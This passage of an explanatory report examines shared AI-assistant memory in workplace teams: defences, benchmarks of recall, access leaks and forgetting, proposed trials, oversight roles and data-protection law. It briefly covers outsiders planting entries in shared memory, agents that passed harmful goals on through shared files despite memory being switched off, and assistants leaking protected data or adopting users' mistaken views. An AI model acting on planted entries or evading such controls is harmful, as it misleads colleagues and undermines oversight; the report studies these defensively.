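Researchers have tested some defences against some of these failures. The table gives the likely effects of five common defences, mostly inferred from how each one works.

| Failure | Provenance labels | Review before sharing | Expiry dates | Separate storage for untrusted content | Notices of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | Show where to check | Works if the reviewer sees the source | Limit how long it lasts | Helps only if the fact came from outside | Tell people who used it, once someone corrects it |
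| Another person's convention | Show whose it is | Can add whose work it applies to | Little effect | Works if each person's conventions stay apart too | Let colleagues object |
| Detail lost in rewriting | Lead back to the original, if it still exists | Works if the reviewer compares the two | Little effect | Little effect | Show what the rewrite changed |
| Outdated entry | Show its age | Little effect, since it was once right | Prompt a new check | Little effect | Work if someone reports the change |
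| Answer bent towards a view | Show whose view it is | Can restore the other side | Little effect | Keeps the view from colleagues, if opinions stay apart too | Little effect |
| Copies taken for confirmation | Show that all lead to one entry | Can reject the copies | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Member's self-serving entry | Show who wrote it | Works unless the writer is the reviewer | Force a second look | Little effect, since the member is trusted | Let colleagues object |
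| Outsider's planted entry | Show that it came from outside | Catches obvious promotion | Limit how long it lasts | Keeps it from passing as a member's instruction | Reveal an entry that nobody meant to add |
| Vendor's choices | Help only if the vendor reveals how it ranks entries | No effect | No effect | No effect | Work if the vendor sends them |

Provenance labels are the most direct answer to false corroboration. They let Dana see when the answers from Ana, Ben and Chen all come from one note. But a label doesn't guarantee that the model will take it into account. Hu and colleagues tested a version of their system that gave each agent other users' preferences, labelled by source and presented as hints without authority. On a coding test scored from 0 to 100, all four models did worse than when they had only their own user's preferences and the shared procedures. Scores fell by about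 1 to 8 points, with the largest drop for Gemma, from 57.63 to 50.05.

Labels can be incomplete as well. Liu and Zhao found that nearly 60% of the entries that seemed unsupported by their own citations had support elsewhere in the conversation. A team that deleted every entry with a weak label would lose a lot of correct information.

Automated reviewers often admit unsupported facts. When Liu and Zhao had three models decide which entries to admit, the models let in 59% to 89% of the unsupported ones, depending on the model and method. Showing the reviewer more of the conversation mainly helped it keep valid entries. One model, for example, kept 94% of the valid entries with incomplete citations, up from 82%. Asking a reviewer to check more details could make it reject more valid entries, even when every detail was true.

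Review worked better against misplaced conventions. Yang and colleagues used a model to remove personal rules from each record before saving it. This cut contamination from 57% to 6% in the Slack test, but only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41% on the hospital databases. In the hospital tests, the memory also contained code, and a rule such as rounding costs to whole numbers could remain in the code after the model had removed it from the text. A person who knows the clients might do better than either kind of automated review, but more slowly.

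No one has measured how well expiry dates work. The results on outdated preferences suggest that removing an old entry from the search could help, since Qwen3-8B did better when it saw only the new one. But true entries would expire too. Liu and Zhao found that both missing and distorted memories harmed later answers, so when an entry expires, the system should prompt someone to check it rather than just remove it. The team could set Marlow's price to expire after three months and give the reason for a past decision no expiry date.

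Separate storage is meant mainly to guard against outsiders. Microsoft says its Copilot assistant distinguishes a user's instructions from outside content, filters known attacks and monitors for new ones, but the company gives no success rate for any of these measures. A team can't simply exclude outside content, because it needs some of it. The date on which Northside's records are complete, for example, came from Northside. A member would have to confirm each such fact before it entered the main memory, which takes effort. The separation also has to cover files. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes experiments in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and switched off their memory feature, and some agents still passed the goals on through shared files.

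Notices of change would help most when someone corrects an entry that others have already used, but nobody has measured their effect either. People would learn to ignore the notices if they got too many, so the software could notify only those whose work relied on the entry. Microsoft advises users to look through what their assistant remembers and delete anything they don't recognise. This is sensible for a personal memory, but in a shared one, one member may need an entry that another doesn't recognise.

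Asking the model to be more careful with memories is an unreliable fix. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memories only when appropriate. This improved its results by 32 points when it had the full conversation and a memory conflicted with the evidence, but lowered them by 13 to 21 points on tasks where it should have used the person's preferences. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average results by 10 to 28 points.

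Changing what the memory keeps has worked better. Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's entries with summaries that included both the user's and the assistant's side, and the rate at which GPT-5.2 adopted users' mistaken moral views fell from 41% to 13%. Accuracy on a separate recall test rose from 73.6% to 75.7%. The researchers don't recommend the method for general use yet because it could not reconcile new information with old summaries, and they expect its performance to worsen as contradictions build up.

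Keeping the original records is a safeguard against that. In the puzzle experiments, agents that could choose what to keep mostly kept the original solutions, and they were about twice as accurate as agents that had to turn everything into lessons. Zhang and colleagues add that keeping original records isn't a complete solution, because they grow without limit and are harder to reuse. Original records also give a team more to search when it has to delete something. For a fact that many people rely on, such as Northside's record date, the extra storage is worth it, since anyone who doubts the summary can still open the clinic's message.

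## How should memory features be tested?

Many of these failures are easier to find in a test than in daily work, but most tests of an assistant's memory have measured only recall, meaning how well it answers questions about earlier conversations. LoCoMo (2024) uses long conversations between two people, and LongMemEval (2025) uses one person's chats with an assistant. LongMemEval tests whether an assistant can find facts, combine information from different sessions, reason about dates, use updated information, and say when the history contains no answer. Researchers still use both tests. According to *Recall What Is Missing* (2026), the conversations average about 16,600 tokens (words or parts of words) in LoCoMo and 115,000 in LongMemEval.

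Better recall is nearly always an improvement when only one person uses a memory, but when several people share it, a correct answer can be a fault. Suppose Dana has told the shared assistant what everyone earns, and Ben asks it about Chen's salary. An assistant that gives Ben the right figure would pass a recall test, even though it shouldn't have told him.

In *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a record can answer a question from whether the assistant may use it for this person, purpose and time. For example, Marlow's old price is the wrong record for finding out what Marlow charges now, but it is needed to show how the price has changed. They also point out that a system can look safe because it fails to find things. An assistant that has lost the salary list can't reveal Chen's salary, but it can't help Dana with the payroll either.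 A useful test therefore has to include both questions the assistant should answer and questions it shouldn't.

### One memory, many people asking

*GateMem*, from June 2026, combines the two. Its 91 invented episodes are set in medical care, offices, education and households, and average 223 turns and 13 people each. The people add facts, correct them, change who may know what, and ask the assistant to delete things. The assistant reads the turns in order and is asked questions at hidden checkpoints, 2,218 in total. It is told who is asking and what the access rules are, but not what the question is meant to test. It can answer, give a partial answer, refuse, or say that it has no memory of the matter. Another model, GPT-4o, judges each reply using notes on what it should include and what it must not reveal.

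The results consist of three rates:

- U, or utility, is the share of legitimate questions that the assistant answers completely and correctly.
- A, or access violations, is the share of questions from people without the necessary permission in which the reply reveals protected information.
- F, or forgetting failures, is the share of questions about deleted information in which the reply reveals or confirms it.

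The overall score is

U × (1 − A) × (1 − F)

An assistant that refuses every question scores zero because U is zero, and one that tells everybody everything scores zero because A is one. The score is the chance that an assistant would correctly handle three questions picked at random, one of each kind. The paper's formal definitions also count the wrong type of reply as a failure, such as a refusal when the assistant should have said it had no memory, but the published figures for A and F count only what the reply revealed.

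Many of the questions are indirect. In one medical episode, a relative asks whether a patient is the one with the dermatology appointment or the one with a chart for a sexually transmitted infection. Some systems gave a partial answer and then confirmed which one it was. In Ana's team, Ben might ask whether the offer that Marlow wanted deleted was below 5 cents. If the assistant said yes, it would have failed to forget the offer, even without mentioning the price.

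### A near tie in the office

The office episodes contain 154 utility questions, 171 access questions and 222 forgetting questions. With GPT-5.4, two ways of supplying the memory came out almost level. One put the full history into the model's input. The other searched the history and filtered the results by who was asking and what the rules allowed that person to see. From the unrounded rates, the scores are:

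Full history: 0.896 × 0.661 × 0.955 ≈ 0.565

Filtered retrieval: 0.760 × 0.801 × 0.937 ≈ 0.570

The difference is too small to mean anything, since two more leaks would have put filtered retrieval behind. But the two designs behaved very differently. Converted back into numbers of questions, the results show 138 good answers to legitimate questions for the full history and 117 for filtered retrieval. The full history revealed protected information 58 times and filtered retrieval 34. For deleted information, the figures were 10 and 14.

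The better design depends partly on how often people ask for information they shouldn't have. Suppose a team asks its assistant 1,000 questions, 20 of which go beyond what the person may know. At the rates in the test, the full history would give about 133 more good answers than filtered retrieval and about three more leaks. The team might accept the extra leaks if they revealed draft slogans, but not if they revealed salaries. It should therefore compare the three rates separately and decide in advance how many leaks it would tolerate. Neither design would satisfy a strict limit, because even filtered retrieval revealed protected information in one out of five access questions.

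Systems built specifically to manage memory did worse than both. The table gives the office results for GPT-5.4:

| Design | Utility (U) | Access violations (A) | Forgetting failures (F) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered retrieval | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% | 0.570 |
| Full history | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% | 0.565 |
| A-MEM | 79.2% | 31.0% | 11.7% | 0.483 |
| Unfiltered retrieval | 74.0% | 29.8% | 9.5% | 0.470 |
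| REMem, searching in several steps | 59.7% | 28.6% | 6.3% | 0.400 |
| REMem, searching once | 58.6% | 29.6% | 6.9% | 0.384 |
| Mem0 | 40.3% | 16.4% | 14.4% | 0.288 |

Mem0 had the fewest access violations, but it also answered only 40% of the legitimate questions. It may have avoided some violations because it failed to find the information.

Filtered retrieval did this well only in the office. In the medical episodes, GPT-5.4 with filtered retrieval answered 37% of legitimate questions and scored 0.318, while the full history scored 0.801. The full history also did better in education and households. But the histories were short. With GPT-4o-mini, the full-history method used about 7,600 tokens per office question, a small fraction of what current models can read. A team that has used an assistant for years would have far more history, so these results don't show that such a team could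 do without a system for selecting memories.

Access violations also varied by model, which a test of recall alone would have missed. Given the full office history, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 90.3% of legitimate questions and had access violations in 19.3% of cases. GPT-5.4 answered about as many but had violations in 33.9%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite answered 88.3% but had violations in 69.0%.

To check GPT-4o's judgements, the researchers had people assess about half of the 579 replies from one run, probably from the medical episodes, which have exactly 579 questions. The people agreed with GPT-4o on at least 97.7% of the labels of each kind, and no rate or score differed by much more than one percentage point. Because they used the same notes as GPT-4o, this shows that the model applied the notes much as a person would, but not that the notes set the right limits.

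The leading models released since June seem to have no published scores yet, although developers can submit results to GateMem's *Memory Governance Leaderboard*. GateMem publishes the judging notes along with the questions, so later scores will be meaningful only if developers keep the notes out of their systems.

### What the answers don't show

GateMem tests only what the assistant says. If Ana tells the assistant to delete Marlow's offer and it later replies that it has no record of one, it passes, even if the offer is still in a backup, a search index or an old summary. GateMem makes no claim about physical erasure, so a company that has promised to erase something also needs to inspect the stored copies.

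An answer also doesn't show what the model read before giving it. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, tested assistants on 10,000 simulated histories of private and group conversations. A search that ignored who was present put forbidden information into the model's input 82% of the time. Yet the answers gave a fact about the wrong person only seven times, so a test for that error alone would have found almost nothing. The histories contained many similar facts about different people, which probably made the 82% higher than in an ordinary office. Still, a model that has read Chen's salary could reveal it if someone words a question differently.

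Liu's own system checked who was present before searching. It put no forbidden item into any of 200,000 inputs, and it found more of the information people were entitled to. The share of needed items among the first five results was 30 percentage points higher than without this check. Wang and colleagues found a smaller gain when they reanalysed 3,767 questions from two other tests. Searching only the right user's records raised the share of needed records among the first 20 results from 43% to 53%.

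Filtering can improve recall because it keeps other people's records from crowding out the right ones. But in Wang and colleagues' tests, the needed records always belonged to the person the question was about, which made the filter easy to apply. In a team, the answer often comes from somebody else. For example, Ben needs to know when Northside's records are complete, but Ana is the one who heard.

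Other researchers have started to examine the memory directly. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a test of whether one user's preferences turn up in the memory supplied for another. Ding and colleagues propose scoring how a system changes and repairs its stored information as well as how it answers. To test Ana's assistant this way, a tester could correct Marlow's price and then check the original entry, Chen's budget summary and the record of who made the change. Asking the assistant what Marlow charges would test only one of the three.

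### A year of group chat

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues*, created EverMemBench, a test with much longer histories. It simulates a year of group chats on five projects in a company of 170 employees. Each project averages nearly a million tokens, and the full test has 2,400 questions.

The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, answered 98% of single-fact questions correctly when it had a project's full history. It got only 27% right when it had to trace one person's work through several conversations. Its accuracy on these questions rose to 88% when the researchers gave it only the passages that contained the evidence. (The paper's abstract reports the 27% figure for this second condition, but the detailed results don't.) The model could evidently do most of the reasoning once it had the right passages. Questions about how long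 something took were harder, and no model got more than 60% of them right even when given the evidence.

Accuracy also fell when questions involved more groups. Averaged over all models and memory systems, it was 54.5% for one group, 33.6% for two and 19.7% for three. Teams that divide memory by project may have the same problem. If Ana's question about Northside depends on a billing chat and a contract chat, an assistant that does well on each chat separately may still fail to connect them.

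MemOS, the best memory system, raised the average accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini from 37% to 43% but lowered that of Gemini-3-Flash, a stronger model, from 73% to 59%. The memory systems passed on only 1,000 to 3,000 tokens per question. This left out a lot of irrelevant text, which helped the weaker model, but also details that the stronger one could have used. A company that changes its model should therefore retest its memory system, since a system that helped the old model may hinder the new one.

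Some of the questions come close to testing a directory. In one example, an assistant has to say who should be responsible for a change to a shared database. The right person defined the database but wrote only about ten relevant messages, while a colleague who only uses it wrote more than 30. Gemini-3-Flash got 97% of questions of this type right with the full history, compared with 80% to 86% when it relied on a memory system. So a strong model can avoid mistaking the person who writes most for the expert, but it may make that mistake more often if the memory system leaves out the messages that show who did what.

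*GroupMemBench* (2026) also found large weaknesses in multi-party conversations. The best memory system averaged 46.0%, and only 27.1% on questions about updated information. A simple keyword search matched or beat most of the memory systems. The designers suspect that these systems discard the wording and conversational structure that group questions depend on. Methods are improving. *RippleMem* (August 2026) describes one that beat the systems it was compared with on seven of EverMemBench's nine question types. Both benchmarks use invented conversations, which may be tidier than a real team's.

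### When the sender may see everything

Access rules can't prevent every workplace leak, because people often ask an assistant to write to someone who has less access than they do. Suppose Ana is allowed to see both Northside's billing history and Marlow's confidential price. If she asks the assistant to explain a bill to Northside, it has to use the billing history and leave out Marlow's price.

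*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 125 invented cases. Some messages went to a manager, a subordinate or a colleague, and others to another part of the organisation or an outsider. In most tests, an AI agent could find four pieces of information that the recipient needed and four that the agent should withhold.

Agents revealed at least one sensitive item in 15.8% of cases with DeepSeek-R1, the lowest rate, and 50.9% with Grok-3, the highest. But with DeepSeek-R1 they shared only 53% of the necessary information, compared with 95% with Grok-3. With GPT-5, the agent revealed something sensitive in 27.8% of cases and shared 93% of the necessary information. Telling it to withhold sensitive information lowered these figures to 21.3% and 81%.

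A user can make leaks more likely without meaning to. When the instructions listed sources for GPT-5 to consult without first removing sensitive ones, the share of cases with a leak nearly doubled. Ana might do the same by telling the assistant to use everything it has on Northside's reminders.

The models all date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may do better. People who checked the labels agreed with between 82.5% and 95% of them. Workplaces also differ about what is sensitive, so a company could write 20 or 30 test cases based on its own rules about who may know what, and rerun them whenever it changes the model or the memory settings.

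### Four trials for the group

An assistant could get full marks on all of these tests while the people who use it become worse at working without it. The people in the tests are scripted, so relying on the assistant can't make them forget a date it has saved or stop asking Chen questions. Lewis's survey could show whether a team's members still trust one another's knowledge, but not whether they would ask the right person.

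The four trials below are proposals based on research into transactive memory. They would work best in a company with, say, 20 similar teams. The company would randomly choose ten to use an assistant with shared memory, while the other ten used the same assistant with shared memory switched off. Any difference between the groups would then be more likely to come from the memory than from the assistant itself. The numerical limits are examples, and a company should set its own before it sees any results.

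| Proposed trial | Measure | Comparison group | Result that should stop the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check members' directories | How often members name a colleague who really knows the subject, before the trial and after three months | Teams without shared memory | Accuracy falls by at least 10 percentage points relative to the comparison teams |
| Withdraw the assistant for a day | Share of routine tasks done correctly, and the time they take | Teams without shared memory, which also lose the assistant that day | Nobody can do an essential task, or the share done correctly is at least 10 points lower than in the comparison teams |
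| Seed a harmless error | Working days until somebody corrects it, and how many people use it first | Teams with the same error in an ordinary shared document | More than half the teams still have the error after ten working days, or fewer correct it than in the comparison teams |
| Replace a member for two weeks | Errors, and questions sent to the wrong person | Teams without shared memory that also replace a member, plus unchanged teams of both kinds | Teams with shared memory and a newcomer make more errors than teams with a newcomer and no shared memory |

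In the first trial, each member would privately name the colleague they would ask about each of a dozen subjects. Somebody outside the team would use a short test, or records of who has solved such problems, to find out who actually knows each subject. The assistant's opinion can't be used to score the members' choices, because the members may have picked up its mistakes.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Chen and Dana are each the expert on three of the 12 subjects. Each is asked about the other nine, which gives 36 answers. If 30 are right before the trial and 24 afterwards, while a comparison team goes from 30 to 29, the change linked to the shared memory is:

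(24 − 30) − (29 − 30) = −5 answers

That is about 14 percentage points, enough to stop the rollout if the average across all the teams were similar. The company can check whether the assistant has a good directory by asking it the same 12 questions. Even if it gets a perfect score, members still need a good directory of their own for days when the assistant is unavailable.

The second trial tests how teams work on a day without the assistant. The comparison teams must lose it too, because people work more slowly without any familiar tool, so a slowdown alone would be little evidence against shared memory. Suppose teams with shared memory normally do 95% of their tasks correctly but only 70% without the assistant, while the comparison teams go from 85% to 80%. Shared memory would still help on average if outages were rare. But the company would have reason to pause the rollout, because a permanent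 loss would leave a team at 70% until it relearned what it had forgotten. The rollout could resume once the teams had a usable copy of the memory and had practised working from it.

Staff should know that such a day will come, but not when, so that they don't prepare for it. Somebody should keep access for emergencies. A single day may not test knowledge the team rarely needs, such as how to end a contract, so the company should add a few practice questions about it.

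At least one member has to know that a seeded error is wrong, and the error has to be harmless, such as the wrong shelf for spare cables. It shouldn't concern clients, pay or safety. Staff would agree in advance to occasional tests, and somebody outside the team would keep a list of the errors and remove any that remained.

The company has to count errors that nobody corrects. If three teams correct theirs after one, two and nine days and a fourth never does, the average for the first three is four days, which is misleadingly low. Measuring the share of teams that correct the error within ten days avoids this because it counts all four. People may also notice an error about cables and not bother to fix it, so somebody should ask them afterwards whether they noticed it. Since the assistant may have copied the error into a summary, the company should also check whether a correction reached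 the copies.

One study related to this trial, *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), measures how often a false memory is still present when researchers check a store shared by AI agents. No people take part, so it can't show whether a colleague would have noticed the false memory. In the earlier experiments where people failed to notice changes to their own stored information, each person worked alone.

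For the last trial, the company could swap members between teams, so nobody would have to leave. Newcomers would need the same training as the people they replaced, as in the 2018 experiment by Argote and colleagues on communication networks and turnover. That experiment also compared four kinds of group, but without an assistant.

Suppose the teams without shared memory make 12 errors per 100 tasks when their membership is stable and 16 with a newcomer, while the teams with shared memory make 8 and 18. The newcomer adds four errors without the memory and ten with it, so the memory reduces errors in stable teams but increases them in teams with a newcomer. If the last figure were 15 instead of 18, replacement would still do more harm with the memory than without it, but the teams would be better off keeping it. The company could then continue using the memory and improve how it updates entries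 when somebody leaves.

After the two weeks, each team should also say what its newcomer is good at. If colleagues name only the subjects the previous person handled, they have not yet learned what the newcomer can do.

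## What should oversight of a group's AI memory cover?

Oversight of shared memory has to last as long as the memory does. A company can run all four trials before adopting shared memory and still have nobody in charge when an entry goes wrong a year later. No one person can see enough to provide this oversight alone. For example, Ana knows whether an entry about Northside is true but can't inspect the vendor's backups, and the vendor, which can inspect them, doesn't know when Northside's records are complete.

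### Who should do what

The table shows one way to divide the work.

| What needs oversight | Who is placed to do it | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant may record | The employer sets limits, and members apply them | A short list of what to keep out, and a notice whenever the assistant saves something |
| Who approves sharing | The team lead, or the member who knows the subject | The proposed entry, its source, and who could read it |
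| What the logs contain | The employer and the vendor, with checks by an outside assessor | Who added, changed or deleted an entry, and who has read the logs |
| How people report errors | Any member or person described can report one, and a named colleague corrects it; a regulator takes complaints about personal data | The entry's source, and the summaries and decisions that rely on it |
| When entries expire | The member responsible for the subject | When somebody last checked each entry |
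| What happens when someone leaves | The team lead and the employer | Entries that name the leaver, and the leaver's own entries and approval rights |
| How the group works without the assistant | The team lead, with notice of changes from the vendor | A recent copy of the memory, and the results of the last practice day |

Deciding what the assistant should not save prevents the most work later, because a salary that was never saved needs no access rule and never has to be deleted. Ana's team might need only one sentence: the assistant may save facts about clients, decisions and who handles what, but nothing about pay, health or a colleague's performance. Members also need a way to stop it from saving. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data-protection authority, suggests letting users turn persistent memory off,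 if necessary only for the riskiest parts of a task. Dana could do this while she drafts a reply to a colleague's request for sick leave.

AEPD also lists what a person needs to supervise an AI system: authority to change the outcome, training, independence, the right information, and enough time for each decision. Time may be the hardest to find. If the assistant proposes 40 team entries a day and Dana needs two minutes to compare each with its source, she will spend 80 minutes a day reviewing them. She could check only the entries that affect clients, money or people, and let in the rest labelled "unchecked". AEPD warns organisations not to blame the supervisor for faults in the system's design, so if Dana approves a wrong price because the screen doesn't show its source, the company should fix the screen.

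Besides the text of an entry, a reviewer could ask for the six properties that Ding and colleagues use to describe stored items:

- authority, or what permits the entry to influence an action;
- scope, or who may use it and for what;
- mutability, or whether anyone can revise or replace it;
- provenance;
- recoverability, or whether the team can undo what followed from it;
- actionability, or whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment.

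Recoverability may be the hardest to achieve. Ding and colleagues say rollback, which reverses an entry and its effects, is the rarest capability in the memory lifecycle.

Neither Ana nor her employer can confirm that a deleted entry is gone from the vendor's indexes and backups, and the vendor has an interest in saying it is. An outside assessor could add a test entry, delete it and look for what remains, but would need access to the stored copies. A system card, the report a laboratory publishes on a new model's abilities and risks, can't confirm deletion by itself, because the software around the model determines what a product saves and keeps.

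Vendors should publish, for each plan, what the assistant saves automatically, who can read it, how the software ranks entries, and how long deleted entries remain stored. Employers have to check these details again after every update. AEPD notes that online providers often change their terms unilaterally and sometimes remove features without notice.

### When an entry describes a colleague

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over information about them, including at work. These rights cover entries such as "Chen looks after clinic data" and "Ben makes mistakes with imports", but not "Northside's records are complete on the third", which isn't about a person. A written directory of who knows what is therefore almost entirely personal data, even if most of the group's other entries aren't.

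According to AEPD, designers have to build an agent's memory so that people can see, correct and erase data about themselves, and restrict or object to its use. This applies to logs as well as memory entries. If Chen asks what the memory contains about him, a search for "Chen" will miss an entry that calls him only "our data person", so whoever answers him has to search for his roles too. AEPD recommends a memory that staff can search by content and that records who has accessed it.

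Chen may disagree with what he finds. Under the GDPR, someone who disputes the accuracy of their personal data can ask the organisation to restrict use of the data while it checks. This suits a shared memory well, since the software could keep "Chen missed the March deadline" but leave it out of answers until Dana has checked it.

The right to erasure doesn't cover data that an employer needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with a legal claim, so the entry "Chen approved Northside's contract" might have to stay. Other people's rights limit what Chen may see. If an entry about him mentions Ben's illness, the employer may have to remove that part before giving him a copy.

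The employer normally has to answer such requests because it decides what the memory is for, which makes it the "controller" under the GDPR. The vendor is usually a "processor" that acts on the employer's behalf. Chen's rights are little use to him if the vendor can't find his entries, so the contract should require the vendor to help. If the vendor also wants to use the entries for its own purposes, such as training models, the employer has to check whether that is lawful.

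UK law also requires personal data to be accurate. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* reports the UK regulator's view that how accurate an organisation's data must be may depend on the risk of harm. An outdated entry that says Ben handles imports might waste ten minutes, but a false entry about his absences could get him fired. Prettys' *Agentic AI*, a law firm's advice for personnel departments, describes an invented detail about an employee's absences that spreads through several systems before anyone notices. As with Marlow's price, correcting only the original entry would leave the copies wrong.

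The GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An assistant that used remembered complaints to decide who gets promoted would probably have such an effect, though one that sends Ana to Chen instead of Ben is unlikely to.

Official documents on AI agents differ in how binding they are. The GDPR is law, and AEPD explains how to apply it. The ICO, the UK regulator, describes its January 2026 report on agents as early thinking, not guidance or a formal expectation. Even so, the law firm Slaughter and May stresses in *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data. It adds that complex data flows can make it harder for people to exercise their rights.

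Other authorities are also working on the subject. Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* lists guidance that Turkey's regulator published in March 2026 and an earlier report by the European Data Protection Supervisor. In August, Norton Rose Fulbright's *The French National Data Protection Authority and the AI and Digital Council* (2026) announced an exploratory French note. AEPD also suggests that organisations could use Singapore's model governance framework for AI agents as a guide when adapting their own rules.

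Chen keeps his rights when he leaves. In the Hivemind design, a leaver's memory becomes what Sundaresan calls a "ghost archive". Authorised colleagues can read it for a set period, but nobody can add to it. This preserves what Chen knew, but if the archive is strictly read-only, nobody can correct it when Chen asks or when Elif finds a mistake. The employer needs a way to correct or remove entries, and a date for deleting the rest.

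### What the logs reveal about staff

AEPD distinguishes between the memory an agent uses and the logs that record what it did. The team needs logs to find out who changed Marlow's price or how Ben came to see Chen's salary. But AEPD warns that logs can become "hyper-surveillance". A log of Ana's questions shows when she works, what she has forgotten, and perhaps which colleagues she avoids asking. Combined with her memory entries, it could give a manager a detailed profile of her behaviour.

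The AEPD recommends logging only what security and traceability require, replacing names with pseudonyms, and setting dates for deletion. Pseudonyms would do little in a team of four, where everybody would recognise the person who keeps asking about contracts. Deleting ordinary questions after a few weeks would help more, though the team needs a lasting record of who changed an entry. It could keep records of who opened sensitive entries for longer, in case one leaks.

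Depending on the country, an employer may also have to consult staff before switching on such logs. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives employee-elected works councils a say in whether employers introduce technical systems that monitor behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any system that can do such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so an assistant that logs each person's questions could well qualify. Only workplaces with at least five permanent employees entitled to vote can elect a works council, which would exclude a team of four. Ana's team could still agree in advance what Dana may look up and when she has to tell the others.

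### A court order to keep deleted chats

An employer can set a deletion date that the vendor can't honour. Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *News outlets ask judge to sanction OpenAI in copyright case* that The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright in late 2023, and that other publishers have since joined the litigation. In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep all its output logs. The magistrate judge refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

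Four months later, Wang (2025) changed course in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. On 13 May she ordered OpenAI to keep and set aside all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even when a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, within days OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she found it too early to judge whether the order was proportionate.

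A customer's plan determined whether the order affected them. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and most use of OpenAI's service for developers. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or developers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but during the order a small company on Team couldn't rely on that as a large one on Enterprise could.

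OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also had to continue preserving logs from accounts associated with web domains the publishers had named, wherever the users were.

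The publishers also wanted to examine ordinary logs that OpenAI still had. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that they first asked for 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed handing over only the conversations that matched search terms. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and a district judge upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

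The court reasoned that even conversations that contained none of the publishers' work could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. It considered the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order enough to protect users' privacy. A person's chat could therefore be in the sample even if it had nothing to do with the dispute.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers accused the company of deleting conversation logs and hiding tools that could search them. By early November the parties were waiting for a ruling that could decide the case without a trial, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

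The May order was about output logs and didn't mention saved memory entries. It still matters for memory, because if Ana deleted an entry and the chat behind it, the vendor might have to keep the chat. However, a vendor can take data out of use without erasing it. OpenAI stored the preserved logs separately and let only a small legal and security team open them. If a vendor did the same with a deleted memory entry, Ben's assistant could no longer use it, although a copy would still exist.

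A team may also need to pause its own deletions. If Ana's company expects a lawsuit from Marlow, it may have to keep the entries about the 4-cent offer, even those due to expire next week. Someone must be able to stop those entries from expiring while keeping them out of everyday answers. Data Privacy and Security Insider advises organisations to treat conversations with AI as records that a court may demand, and to specify in their contracts what the vendor keeps and for how long.

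### Will people share less if someone is watching?

The most useful entry in a shared memory may also be the most embarrassing. If Ana records that "I undercharged Northside for three months because I misread the contract," she could save the next person from the same mistake. But she may keep it to herself if she thinks her employer will read it before her pay review.

Sundaresan suspects that people contribute less to a central store, but this remains untested, and the evidence he cites is mixed. In a 2017 study of military officers, Son and colleagues found that close monitoring by supervisors reduced knowledge sharing by damaging the officers' relationships with those supervisors. Pei and colleagues (2026) found that monitoring meant to help employees develop was associated with more knowledge sharing, while monitoring meant to deter them had no significant effect.

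These findings can both be true, because being watched by a superior who is looking for mistakes differs from having someone check your work to help you improve. But neither result shows how people behave when an assistant quietly saves what they type. Pei and colleagues found an association, which could also arise because people who already share a lot take a kinder view of why their employer monitors them.

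If purpose matters, staff have to believe the purpose their employer states, so announcing a good one isn't enough. Ana has more reason to believe that the logs are for fixing errors if her manager can't open them during her pay review. The company could let one person outside her line of management search the logs, and only after somebody reports a problem.

Where the company stores the memory also affects what it can see. With a central store, a colleague can correct an entry in one place, an auditor can follow its history, and the company can answer Chen's request for his data with one search. In a federated system such as Hivemind, the company might have to ask every colleague to search their own entries. Sundaresan cites a 2009 study by Razmerita and colleagues as evidence that people contribute more willingly when they keep control of their data. He accepts that a system whose operator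 can't read the content is incompatible with a mandatory audit trail, and that closely regulated organisations may do better with central storage.

Even in a federated system like Hivemind, whoever runs the server can see who contacted whom. Sundaresan advises organisations that find this sensitive to run the server themselves. That keeps the information from an outside company but gives it to the employer, who may be the one the staff are worried about.

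A mixed arrangement would avoid some of these problems. Facts about clients, prices and decisions could go into a central memory with a full history, because other people act on them. Unfinished ideas, doubts and notes on one's own mistakes could stay in private memories that the employer doesn't routinely open. Some useful lessons would stay private too, but Ana could share hers without the embarrassing part. A note such as "Northside's contract has two price lists, and the second one applies" would help her colleagues just as much.

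### What five people need and what a hospital needs

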